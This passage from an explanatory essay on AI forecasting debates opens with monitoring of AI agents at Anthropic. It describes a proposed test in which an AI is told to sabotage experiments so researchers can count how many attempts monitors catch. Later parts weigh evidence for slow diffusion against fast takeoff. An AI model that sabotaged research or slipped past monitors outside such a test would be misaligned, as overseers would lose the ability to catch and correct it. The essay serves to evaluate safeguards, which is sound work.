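Tests of control have a similar limit. A monitoring system at Anthropic blocked about one in 47,000 of the actions that the company's agents attempted in August, according to IT之家. The low rate could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses many actions it should block. To find out which, Chan and colleagues propose telling an AI system to sabotage experiments in a copy of the company's research environment and counting how many attempts the monitors catch.

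If the monitors miss many attempts, the safeguards are inadequate even for today's AI. If they catch nearly all of them, the safeguards work against today's AI, but a superhuman AI might use methods nobody thought to test. Companies could learn somewhat more by pairing weak monitors with much stronger attackers and measuring how quickly detection worsens as the gap in ability widens. That trend would be better evidence than a single good score, but applying it to superhuman AI would still require extrapolation.

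### What would change each side's mind

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a new capability affects only the first of four stages between invention and social change. A higher score or a famous proof does not show that companies can turn the ability into a dependable product, or that institutions will reorganise around it. Narayanan and Kapoor can therefore keep their view after such results without contradicting themselves. For the same reason, low use of AI in hospitals does not require Kokotajlo and colleagues to change their view.

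Evidence about the later stages should matter more to Narayanan and Kapoor. Slow diffusion would look much less likely if hospitals, banks and courts gave new models real authority within a year or two of release and kept doing so without serious failures. Their claim that AI must learn from the real world would be weaker if a system trained entirely in a data centre could do unfamiliar jobs well after a few days' practice. They could also make their concession about recursive self-improvement easier to test by saying how large a speed-up would count.

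The AI 2027 camp has already made numerical forecasts that evidence could contradict. Kokotajlo's median estimates of coding uplift imply that by the end of 2027, coding will be about 13 times as fast as it would be without AI. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, so a stall would be surprising. If careful trials inside a leading company still found only a twofold or threefold speed-up at the end of 2027, the case for a takeoff before 2030 would be much weaker.
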